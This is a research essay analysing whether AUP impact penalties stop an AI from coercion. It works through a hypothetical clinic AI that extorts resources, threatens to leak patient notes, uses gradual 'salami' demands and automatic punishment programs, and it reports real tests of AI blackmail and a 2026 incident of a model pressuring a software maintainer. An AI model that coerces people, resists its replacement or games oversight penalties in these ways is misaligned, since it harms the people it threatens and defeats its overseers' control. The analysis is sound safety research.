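An AI that builds up leverage gradually is always penalized. Compared with gaining the same leverage all at once, the penalty is slightly smaller for a 30 per cent gain in ability and far smaller for a hundredfold gain. Under the default settings, ability can't exceed 250, so only an AI that started at 2.5 or less could grow a hundredfold.

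A logarithmic penalty can still be too small to matter. The AI that needs 100 steps to guess the archive's password incurs a penalty of 0.0027 for each guess. The total for 100 guesses is about 0.27, the same as for filing 100 lab results. The penalty applies to every step of the break-in, but it doesn't make breaking in less attractive than ordinary work.

Turner criticized this divisor in 2020. He thought an AI could go from half of the maximum attainable reward to 90 per cent mostly by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90 to 99 per cent would probably mean taking power from people. On the clinic's scale, the first change is from 125 to 225 and the second is from 225 to 247.5. The 2019 formula treats these as gains of 80 and 10 per cent, so the second change, which worried Turner more, incurs an eighth of the first's penalty.

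His increase-only version instead penalizes gradual gains more than sudden ones, because each step along the best path to a lasting gain adds a penalty of roughly λ, however small the step. If the concession serves the AI's primary goal, the 100 guesses would incur a total penalty of about 67, while finding the password in an email and using it at once would incur 0.67. An honest project that took 100 steps to produce results would also incur about 67.

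The 2018 version avoids the discount more simply, by measuring impact against a fixed reference action such as making a paperclip. Its unit is the smallest non-zero effect the AI has ever calculated for that action, so the unit can shrink but never grow as the AI gains ability. If making a paperclip changes ability by 0.1, raising ability from 100 to 200 uses at least 1,000 units, whether the AI takes one action or ten.

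Overman and Bayati drop the divisor too, but their method has a different weakness against gradual coercion. It adjusts λ during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, each safe action lowers the penalty weight λ by 0.005, and each full loss of 1 raises it by 0.095. This keeps the long-run rate of recorded losses near the target. But if a demand is too small for anyone to record as a loss, the method treats it as a safe action and lowers λ for the next demand.

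### Leverage that stops counting

Because the baseline moves, the AI is not penalized further for keeping a concession it has won. The clinic AI incurs a penalty of 0.201 when it extorts the server and none in the following years, however much losing the server harms the clinic.

Suppose the AI sets up a program that threatens the manager every month, and the manager's concessions will raise the AI's ability from 100 to 130 within a year. Under the waiting comparison, if the AI foresees this and the wait lasts a year, it incurs the full penalty of 0.201 when it sets up the program. From then on, doing nothing includes letting the monthly threats continue. If the AI later cancelled the program and gave up everything it had gained, its ability would fall from 130 to 100 and it would incur a further penalty of about 0.155.

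The 2018 budget has a different gap, because it resets at the end of each period. With a budget of 10 points per period, an AI could raise its attainable utility from 100 to 200 in ten periods without exceeding the budget. However, the AI judges its plans only by what happens before the current period ends, so it has no reason to extort anything for use in the next one. The risk is that it acquires leverage for this period's work and still has it when the budget resets.

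Turner suggested a long period, such as 100 years. The reset would then hardly matter to a clinic, but a single budget would have to cover a century of filing. Under his rule about certain shutdown, an AI that was sure someone would replace it within the century would do no work.

Leverage can also grow while the AI does nothing. Suppose the clinic lets its AI take over appointments as well as records. Three years later, the staff have forgotten how to run either by hand, and the manager would rather buy the AI a server than see it stop working. The AI's ability has risen from 100 to 130 because people have come to depend on it. Fear can grow the same way, for instance if staff keep repeating a story about what happened to someone who opposed the AI.

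AUP can penalize this growth only at the action that set it off. When the AI takes over the appointments, the penalty depends on what it foresees and how far ahead the comparison looks:

- it is certain that the dependence will develop, and the wait lasts three years: 0.201
- it sees a one in ten chance of this, and the wait lasts three years: 0.020
- the wait lasts a week: 0

If the AI misses the growth in its leverage at that point, no later penalty accounts for it. The AI already holds the leverage when it threatens to stop working, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 0.0027.

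### Demands too small to resist

The penalty discourages an AI from making a large demand, and so does the possibility that people will refuse or switch it off. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a series of small demands can get around this resistance in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats.

He called these "salami tactics" and illustrated them with a child whose parents have forbidden going in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in it. When nobody objects, the child stands up, then wades gradually deeper, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight. Each step went only slightly beyond what the parents had just allowed.

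According to Schelling, this works because most commitments have unclear limits. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every country will ignore some trespassing, and usually nobody knows exactly how much. An intruder can test the limit with a small incident and call it an accident if the country resists. If the country doesn't resist, the intruder has a precedent for something slightly larger.

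The clinic AI could do the same. Suppose it wants computing time equivalent to a permanent server, worth 30 points of ability, and makes ten requests worth 3 points each. It first asks for an extra hour overnight and remarks that overloaded systems sometimes send patient files to the wrong address. If the manager protests, the AI can say it was only warning about errors. If the manager agrees, it can then ask for another hour and make the remark about stray files a little more specific. By the tenth request, the manager understands that the remark is a threat but has already given in nine times.

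If each opportunity would disappear unless the AI took it, the 2019 formula gives a penalty of 0.0201 for the first request and 0.0158 for the tenth. The total is 0.178, compared with 0.201 for demanding the server outright. Gradual requests therefore reduce the penalty by only about 11 per cent, so Turner's argument holds up well on this point.

The manager's reaction makes a much larger difference. Suppose an outright demand for the server would raise the chance of shutdown from its normal 5 per cent to 60 per cent. The AI's expected ability would fall from 95 to 0.40 × 130, or 52, and the waiting comparison would add a penalty of about 0.30. With ten small requests that alarm no one, the chance of shutdown stays at 5 per cent and expected ability rises to 123.5. So AUP registers nearly all of the leverage, but the approval incentive, which was the stronger protection, disappears.

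Schelling didn't think salami tactics always succeed. He wrote that the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time and misjudged how much the United States would tolerate. He suggested that a country unable to define its limits exactly could gain a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to, much as an occasional booby trap can serve the same purpose as a tripwire.

This would suit the clinic. Suppose the manager shuts the AI down after one demand in 20, at random, and there is no other risk of shutdown. An AI that demands the server in one go has an expected ability of 0.95 × 130, or 123.5, so the demand is still worthwhile. An AI that makes ten small demands has about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown, so its expected ability falls to about 78. Random enforcement therefore works better against a series of small demands than against a single large one, but the manager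 has to be willing to lose a useful AI over an extra hour of computing time.

The ten requests work best if the manager thinks each one is the last, since a manager who expects the whole series may also refuse the first. Schelling pointed out that a threat must come with an assurance that giving in will end the matter, and the victim must believe it. Someone who makes one large demand also has trouble proving in advance that they won't make another, and Schelling noted that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem.

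Schelling described another kind of gradual pressure that suits an AI even better. He observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force and can instead turn off the water and electricity and wait. This does little harm on the first day and leaves the tenant to decide whether to move out. Blockades work similarly.

An AI that a clinic depends on can halt the clinic's work by doing nothing. Suppose the AI stops filing for ten steps, the backlog grows, and the manager installs a server to try to get the system moving again. If the server raises the AI's ability to achieve its primary goal from 100 to 130, the plan is worth 0.996¹⁰ × 130, or about 125, after discounting for the delay. The penalty is zero because no version of AUP penalizes inaction. AUP itself therefore gives the AI no reason to keep working, though the manager might well replace an AI that stopped.

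### Comparing with the starting state

A designer could try to penalize accumulated leverage by comparing the AI's present ability with its ability on the day it started. An AI that had gone from 100 to 130 would incur a penalty of 0.201 at every step, however slowly it had grown and whether or not it had acted. At the default discount, the penalties for keeping the extorted server forever would total about 50. Dividing by the starting ability would also remove the logarithmic discount.

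With a starting-state baseline, the AI couldn't escape the penalty by shifting the baseline either. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* points out that this baseline doesn't depend on anything the AI has done, so the penalty works like an ordinary reward for being in some states rather than others. The usual AUP baseline, by contrast, depends on the state just before each action, which the AI's earlier actions helped produce.

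Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about when the world is arranged as people want it. A starting-state baseline assumes that people had arranged things well before the AI began. The usual baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to what the AI does. The second assumption is more realistic for most work, but it fails under coercion. A manager who installs a server out of fear is also responding to the AI, and the result becomes the new baseline.

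The starting-state baseline also has serious faults. If the clinic bought a faster server for everyone, the AI would incur a penalty of 0.201 per step for an upgrade it didn't cause, and would have a reason to sabotage the upgrade. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports this kind of interference from an AI in a small test world.

This penalty can also give the AI an incentive to undo good work. Suppose merging the clinic's duplicate records earns a reward of 1 and makes the AI 5 per cent more able to achieve every auxiliary goal. The penalty is 0.0335 for each step that the records stay merged, or about 8.4 in total if they stay merged forever. The AI does best by collecting its reward and then splitting the records again. The same incentive would lead it to return an extorted server after using it. People would welcome that, but the formula doesn't distinguish it from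 splitting the records.

For coercion, the worst fault of this baseline is that it penalizes the AI for allowing shutdown. An AI that was running on its first day starts with an ability of 100, and letting the manager switch it off would reduce that to zero, for a penalty of 0.67. If it threatens to publish the psychiatric notes unless the manager leaves it running, its ability stays at 100 and the penalty is zero. A baseline that counts slow growth in leverage therefore gives the AI a reason to make the threat that the waiting comparison penalizes most heavily.

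## Whether a penalized AI can make its threats credible

Every successful threat in the clinic so far has depended on the manager thinking the AI might carry it out. Otherwise the manager would concede nothing, and there would be nothing for AUP to penalize. Turner argued in 2018 that people would disbelieve at least some threats from an AI under AUP. If that were true of threats in general, extortion would fail however small the penalty was.

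### How much belief a threat needs

When people doubt a threat, the usual reason is that carrying it out would hurt the threatener and, after a refusal, achieve nothing. The economist Daniel Ellsberg started from this problem in a March 1959 lecture, which the RAND Corporation published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In his model, the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible: threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational themselves.

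A threat can work even if the victim isn't certain it will be carried out. Ellsberg's lecture opens with a New York bank teller who handed over $3,420 after a woman claimed in a note that the glass on his ledge held acid. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman illustrates the teller's decision by setting the damage to him at 0 if he refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he refuses and she punishes him. Complying is better whenever the chance of punishment is above 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

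The same calculation applies to Alice, who can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself and demands $1,000. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives what each of them would end up with:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or drops it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

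Let q be the chance, in Bob's view, that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Refusing leaves him with 10,000 × (1 − q) on average, and paying leaves him with 9,000. Paying is better when

10,000 × (1 − q) < 9,000, or q > 0.10

Bob should therefore pay if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent. The threshold would be 0.1 per cent if Alice demanded $10, and 90 per cent if she demanded $9,000.

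If Bob knows that Alice cares only about money and will decide again after a refusal, he should set q, his probability that she will then press the button, to zero. To get anything from him, she has to commit beforehand to pressing it if he refuses. That commitment makes her money on average if the chance that Bob gives in is above one third, because she gains $1,000 if he gives in and loses $500 if he refuses.

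Alice could also commit to only a chance of carrying out her threat. Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, that if carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener too much for the threat to be believable, a risk of the same harm can replace it. If Alice bound herself to a 15 per cent chance of pressing the button, refusing would cost Bob $1,500 on average, still more than she is asking for. Her own expected cost after a refusal would fall from $500 to $75, and the threat would be worthwhile if Bob had a 7 per cent chance of giving in.

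Small demands are a problem for AUP because they can succeed even when people barely believe the threat. Suppose the clinic's manager thinks releasing a patient's psychiatric notes would be 100 times as bad as giving up one night of computing time, and about seven times as bad as paying for a permanent server. The critical risk, above which the manager gives in, is then 1 per cent for the night and about 15 per cent for the server. An AI that prefers small demands because their penalties are lower will therefore also be choosing the demands that need the least belief.

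Threateners do have a reason to make the smallest threat that works, because the threat may fail or the harm may happen by accident. Without those risks, there would be no limit on how terrible a threat could be, since a successful threat is never carried out, as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out. The argument assumes that the harm also hurts the threatener. Publishing the notes would hurt the clinic AI only through how people responded.

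### Turner's argument from the last action

Turner's argument was about an AI that uses a threat to force its overseers to leave it running until a shutdown they had already planned. He thought they wouldn't believe the threat, because they could tell it was "the last action in its plan".

In the 2018 version's waiting comparison, the AI does nothing after the action being judged. An AI that stops after making a threat never carries it out, so people who expected it to stop could safely refuse its demands.

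But the AI stops only in the calculation. The real AI acts again on the step after it sends its threat, and it could publish the notes then. The manager is dealing with the real AI, so the imagined stop gives them no reason to be confident that it won't publish them.

The calculation would even be dangerous if it assumed that the manager saw through the threat. If the manager has a 90 per cent chance of giving in, and the concession would raise the AI's ability from 100 to 120, the expected gain is 18 points and the penalty is about 0.121 under the 2019 formula. But if the AI's model predicted that the manager was certain to refuse because of the imagined stop, the penalty would be zero, even though the AI would still get its computing time nine times out of ten.

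The 2018 formula doesn't build in this mistake. It has the AI predict each observation only from its past actions and observations, not from its future plans. The predicted manager therefore reacts to the message the same way whether or not the AI is about to stop, and an immediate concession counts in full.

A manager who waits to see what happens is a harder case. Suppose the manager has a 50 per cent chance of giving in at once and, if they don't, an 80 per cent chance of giving in after a reminder. If the AI stopped after its first message, only the 50 per cent chance would count, for a penalty of 0.067. But the reminder is also an action. If the AI would otherwise lose the chance to send it, the reminder raises expected ability from 100 to 116, for a penalty of 0.107. The AI needs to send it half of the time, so the expected total is again about 0.121. AUP can therefore measure this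 threat correctly, but only because people believe it.

A better reason to doubt threats from an AI under AUP is that the penalty discourages it from carrying them out. Suppose the manager refuses, and publishing the notes would raise the chance of shutdown from 5 to 60 per cent. The AI's expected ability would fall from 95 to 40, and the waiting comparison gives a penalty of 0.67 × 55/95, or about 0.39. Letting the matter drop incurs no penalty. Even if nobody would react, publishing would take a step and incur the usual penalty of 0.0027. An AI that decided afresh after each refusal, and had nothing to gain from punishing, would therefore never punish anyone.

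*Factors of extortion scenarios* raises a similar doubt about an AI that isn't penalized. In one example, the AI threatens to kill an engineer if it later takes over the world without his help. It would have no further use for the threat after taking over, so it is unclear how it could convince him that it would follow through.

### Harm that needs no further decision

The AI can remove this doubt by arranging the punishment in advance. Slantchev calls the extreme form automatic fulfilment, in which a system retaliates by itself and nobody can stop it. The best-known example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to deter anyone because the Soviets haven't told the Americans about it.

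In the clinic, the AI could achieve the same effect by setting up a program that will publish the notes at midnight unless the manager signs. Turner's argument doesn't apply to this program, because the threat remains believable even if the AI does nothing after setting it up.

Setting the harm to happen automatically makes the threat easier for AUP to measure, because the waiting comparison then includes everything the program causes, even a concession the manager makes only at the last minute.

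Automatic systems can also go off by mistake. Slantchev notes that a warning system sensitive enough to detect a real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a falling satellite. A faulty program might publish the notes even after the manager had signed. AUP would count the AI's own expected losses from such an accident but not the patient's.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

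An AI that deals with the same people for years may have a reason to punish them for refusing a demand. Carrying out one threat makes the next more credible, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, and backing down makes it less credible. According to Slantchev, reputation works this way only if the players care enough about the future, expect to keep dealing with each other, and apply what they learn in one case to others.

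Under the default settings, the clinic AI has a discount factor of 0.996 per step, so it gives substantial weight to future reward. Suppose that publishing the notes would reduce its later primary reward by 5 because the staff would restrict its work, but that a record of following through would win it an extra concession worth 1 every 20 steps. Those concessions are worth about 12 in total after discounting. Publishing would therefore leave the AI about 7 better off, which gives the manager good reason to believe the threat.

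AUP counts this as a gain in power. If the reputation and the restrictions affect every auxiliary goal in the same way, and missing the deadline would reveal the threat as a bluff, publishing raises the AI's ability from 100 to 107. The penalty is about 0.047, which is tiny compared with the gain of 7 in primary reward. Under the 2018 version of AUP, a budget of five points would block publishing.

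Turner's argument is more persuasive when everyone knows that the AI will soon be gone. If the clinic will replace it in 100 steps, the AI could get at most five more concessions, worth about 4 in total. It would lose 5 by publishing the notes, so it would do better by backing down.

Game theory gives a stronger result. On the AI's last day, a reputation for carrying out threats is no use to it, so it won't punish a refusal and the manager can ignore its threat. Punishing a refusal the day before can't make the last day's threat more believable, so the manager can ignore that day's threat too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Slantchev uses this kind of backward reasoning to show how a step-by-step exchange of land for security might never begin. In practice, he expects both sides to take a few steps, because neither is sure of the other's incentives. A manager who can't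 be sure what an AI is after is in the same position, and with a critical risk of 1 per cent, even a small chance that the AI would punish a refusal could make the manager give in.

Reputation can also spread between copies of an AI. If one clinic's AI published a patient's notes, managers at 999 other clinics with the same system would have reason to take their own copy's threats seriously. Those copies would gain leverage without doing anything, so they would incur no penalty for it. The copy that published the notes would bear the whole penalty, so it would be unlikely to publish them unless the copies shared a goal.

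### What it costs to give up options

Committing to a punishment means giving up the option of backing down. This would be pointless for someone acting alone, but it can help when other people respond to it. Slantchev gives the example of a crisis in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. When neither side can commit, Slantchev considers the most likely result to be that each escalates a fifth of the time, which gives each side −0.2 on average. But if one side visibly removes its option of backing down, the other's best choice is to give way. The first side then gets 1, which is 1.2 more than its average without the commitment.

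AUP can penalize both the option an AI gives up to make a threat credible and the ability it gains from the threat. Suppose the clinic AI can bind itself only by giving up access to a useful system. This lowers its ability on every goal from 100 to 80, and the threat then restores the 20 points. The table assumes that the manager is certain to give in and that the chance to make the threat would otherwise disappear. In the first row, the AI doesn't yet foresee anyone to threaten.

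| What the AI does | Penalty, 2019 formula | Penalty, increase-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Binds itself, with no threat in prospect | 0.134 | 0 |
| Makes the threat later | 0.168 | 0.67 |
| Does both in a single action | 0 | 0 |
| Does both in a single action, giving up options that matter only for the auxiliary goals | 0 | 0.67 |

If the AI binds itself first and makes the threat in a separate step, the 2019 formula penalizes the loss from the first step and the gain from the second. The total penalty is about 0.30, more than twice the 0.134 for a 20-point gain that required no commitment. The increase-only version doesn't penalize the AI for binding itself, only for the threat.

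If a single action brings a gain of 20 and a loss of 20 on the same auxiliary goal, the two cancel, just as a gain and a risk of shutdown can. A gain on one goal doesn't cancel a loss on another, so if the AI gained 20 points on 15 of its auxiliary goals and lost 20 on the other 15, the penalty would be the full 0.134.

Separating the steps doesn't prevent this if the AI plans ahead. Once it has bound itself to the threat, its ability already includes the concession it expects to extort, so that gain cancels the loss from binding itself. It therefore has the leverage before it makes the threat, and the penalty for each step is only about 0.0027.

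In the third row, the AI has no motive because it gains nothing on its primary goal either. The last row is dangerous because the AI's ability to achieve its primary goal rises from 100 to 120, while the options it gave up hide the gain on every auxiliary goal. Turner's increase-only version has the advantage of tracking the primary goal, which reveals the gain. However, critics have argued more generally that the penalty weakens when an AI can restrict its own future actions, and Turner broadly agreed.

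People can give up options too. Slantchev describes a president who resists pressure for concessions by leaving the final decision to a more hawkish Congress. If the clinic required an outside board to approve any extra computing time, the manager couldn't grant it out of fear, so the AI would gain nothing by threatening the manager. The AI would have to believe this beforehand. Otherwise it might start the midnight program against someone with no power to stop it.

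## What experiments show about penalties and threats

Researchers have tested AUP in small simulated worlds where the AI has nobody to threaten. Others have shown that AI systems sometimes threaten people, but those systems had no AUP penalty. The evidence on how AUP treats coercion is therefore indirect, though it bears on some disputed points, including whether a penalty needs to count gains in ability at all.

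### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments in five grid worlds. The agent could move one square or do nothing, for at most 20 steps, and earned a reward of 1 for its task. The researchers also took 2 off its score if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never saw that deduction. The side effects were:

- pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
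- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

Each trial used a new set of 30 random auxiliary goals. One AUP agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 practice episodes, and the researchers averaged its scores over 50 trials. The others planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. They differed in the baseline they used to measure changes and in which changes they counted toward the penalty. The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome.

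| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with waiting comparison | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP learned by trial and error, one-step comparison | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
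| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The off-switch world is the closest to extortion, because disabling the switch leaves the agent with more ability than doing nothing would. The agent penalized only for losses of ability disabled the switch, and so did the agent using relative reachability. This supports Turner's decision to penalize gains.

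The trial-and-error agent, which looked only one step ahead, left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1. At weights that high, it could not finish its task in the other worlds. The planning agent left the switch alone at the default weight, but it had to give up its task because it could not reach its goal without disabling the switch. A designer would likewise want a clinic AI to give up its task if it could complete it only by threatening someone.

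The pacing person is a much weaker test. They do not react to the agent, and the agent cannot communicate with them. If it bumps into them, they disappear from the grid. The person is protected because some of the random goals reward situations in which they are still there, and a collision makes those situations unreachable. A successful threat is different because the manager is still there afterward and the AI has lost nothing.

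Using five random goals in the penalty was enough to prevent side effects, which Turner and colleagues took as evidence that abilities tend to rise and fall together. The result provides little evidence about narrow concessions, because nobody in these worlds could make one.

### A larger game

The grid worlds had only dozens of possible states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images of the game.

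On four tasks, the AUP agent's side effects were about 28, 39, 63 and 75 per cent of those of an agent trained the same way without the penalty. It earned more reward than that agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other.

On the task where the researchers varied the number of auxiliary goals, average reward fell from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised them, because extra goals had improved results in the grid worlds. If a designer lengthened the list of goals to catch narrow concessions, the AI might stop doing useful work before the list covered them.

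SafeLife has no people in it, and the researchers wrote that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent." The AI can damage the game's green cells, but it cannot make them comply by threatening them.

### A penalty based on ethical judgments

In 2026, Overman and Bayati tested their generalized AUP on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players often have to choose between winning and behaving well. The games include characters whom a player can mistreat.

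A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each available action for its value in the game. Five judges, all run on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty was the total difference between the judges' scores for an action and their scores for a baseline action. Since the games have no option to do nothing, the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

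The designer chose a target rate of violations, and the method adjusted the penalty weight during play to meet it. These are the averages for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

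The penalty halved violations at the 10 per cent target. Reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a drop smaller than the margin of error on either figure. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the penalty cut violations from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent at the same target, but the agent kept only 76 per cent of its reward.

These results don't show whether AUP treats leverage as power, because the judges score ethics rather than the AI's ability. A judge that scores respect for autonomy and consent could give a threat a low score even if the threat gained the AI nothing. In that respect, the method is closer to the critics' proposal to watch what happens to people.

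An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that doing nothing is the baseline in the clinic, and that the judges' scores for a polite request differ from it by 1 point in total, while their scores for a threat differ by 26. Suppose the AI values doing nothing at 2, the request at 6 and the threat at 9. The request then wins at any weight between 0.12 and 4:

- the request beats the threat when 6 − λ > 9 − 26λ, or λ > 0.12
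- the request beats doing nothing when 6 − λ > 2, or λ < 4

Under the original AUP, no weight made the clinic AI prefer politely requesting computing time to using a more effective threat to get the same amount. Here, a wide range of weights makes it prefer the request, provided that the judges recognize the threat.

The automatic adjustment causes a different problem, because it lets the AI keep making threats. With the experiment's step size and a 10 per cent target, each threat recorded as a full violation raises the weight by 0.09, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The weight starts at zero, so the AI makes two threats, stops, and then makes another about once every ten steps for as long as it has the chance. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method that aims for a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It is also poorly suited to blackmail, where a clinic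 would want the rate to be zero.

### AI systems that have threatened people

The email test that LawAI described comes from *Agentic misalignment*, by the AI company Anthropic. In the test, a language model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive, Kyle, will replace it at 5 p.m. that day, and that he is having an affair. Nobody tells it to use the affair against him.

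The researchers tested 16 models, with 100 samples per model in each version of the scenario. In one version, the model had an assigned goal that its replacement would work against. In another, it had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's priorities. Some of the blackmail rates were:

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
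| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the planned replacement of the model and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The models therefore seem to have made threats for a purpose, as Turner's argument requires. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in most samples even when it had no assigned goal, so the purpose was not always to achieve an assigned goal.

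These rates don't predict how often an AI would blackmail someone in a real workplace. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Anthropic stressed it had deliberately limited the models' choices. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board could not be reached. Anthropic found that models preferred ethical options when they had them, and at the time it knew of no such case outside tests. The results also describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since surpassed them.

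The artificial setting may have lowered the rates too. In a separate version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the samples where it stated the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it stated it was in a test.

Three direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

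*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether the prospect of detection would do better. The researchers told Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 how likely an audit was, with chances ranging from 0 to 95 per cent. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose. Warnings that engineers would lose their jobs, or that other copies of the AI would be shut down, had no consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged those consequences.

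This partly supports the idea behind the approval incentive, because the models responded to the chance that people would find out. But an audit differs from shutdown, and these models expected deactivation anyway. The study also did not test AUP's unusual prediction that a moderate chance of shutdown can lower the penalty for a threat by cancelling out the threat's expected gain.

### What AUP would have had to measure

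In Anthropic's first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 had seven minutes left and listed five options: accept being replaced, threaten Kyle, tell his wife about the affair, tell all the employees, or ask Kyle to discuss the matter.

To judge these options, AUP would have needed to estimate the AI's chance of still running after 5 p.m. under each one. Suppose its ability on every auxiliary goal would be 100 if it survived and zero if it did not. With invented chances of survival, the waiting comparison gives these penalties at the default weight:

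| Option | Chance of survival | Expected ability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the replacement | 2% | 2 | 0 |
| Ask Kyle to discuss it | 4% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Tell Kyle's wife | 20% | 20 | 6.03 |
| Threaten Kyle | 50% | 50 | 16.08 |

The threat incurs by far the largest penalty, so this case favors Turner. The AI already holds the leverage here, because its job gives it access to the emails. AUP can still detect the threat because Kyle's plan would take away the AI's other abilities by 5 p.m.

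The result depends on the wait extending past that time. If each email took a minute, a one-step comparison would give a penalty of only about 0.0027. The AI would also need a reasonable estimate of Kyle's chance of giving in.

A polite appeal with a 50 per cent chance of saving the AI would also get a penalty of 16.08, so the table doesn't show that AUP recognizes blackmail. Penalizing the appeal is arguably what a designer would want here, since AUP is supposed to stop an AI from interfering with its own shutdown. If the AI were certain that it would be replaced, its ability after doing nothing would be zero, so the 2019 formula would have to divide by zero.

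A language model also doesn't come with auxiliary Q-values. Someone would have to train a second system to estimate how well the assistant could achieve 30 other goals after each possible email. Estimating only the assistant's chance of avoiding shutdown might be enough in Kyle's case, because shutdown affects every goal, but it would not be if the assistant were trying to get Kyle to approve one expense claim.

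### Pressure on a real software maintainer

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on someone outside a simulation during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced AI models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine affected runs out of 43.

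In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, according to an AISI statement quoted by Out-Law. The maintainer spotted the code and refused.

Both organizations published further investigations in October. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, summarizes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 continued even after learning that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

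The published accounts describe pressure and deception, but no threat to harm the maintainer if they refused. The incident is still relevant to AUP because the AI sought a concession that would have given it access to other people's systems. It had no leverage over the maintainer beforehand and had to invent people to create some, so this looks like the new leverage that AUP penalizes most reliably.

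However, AISI found that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning. AUP calculates the penalty from the AI's own predictions, so if Mythos 5 had expected everything it broke into to vanish when the test ended, a comparison made after that point would have shown no gain in ability.

### Whether a trained model would pursue the penalized reward

All the clinic calculations assume an AI that works out the AUP reward for each option and picks the option with the highest. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner warned against assuming that training produces such an AI. He argued that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it during training, and that the trained AI may not care about reward at all. An AI rewarded for tidy records might come to value tidy records, pleasing the manager, or something its designers never considered.

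For a language model, the penalty would influence behaviour only through training. A planning AI that had to merge the clinic's duplicate records chose the threat because the threat scored 0.99 and honest work scored 0.80. A model in training would learn to prefer the threat only if it tried both options and the difference in reward was large enough to affect learning. If the model never threatened anyone during training, AUP would have had no threat to penalize, and the model's later behaviour would depend on how it generalized from other experience.

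This makes it harder to predict a trained model's behavior from the size of a penalty. The model may still take the psychiatric notes in a new situation despite a large penalty for doing so, and it won't necessarily look for chances to make a modest threat just because the penalty is small.

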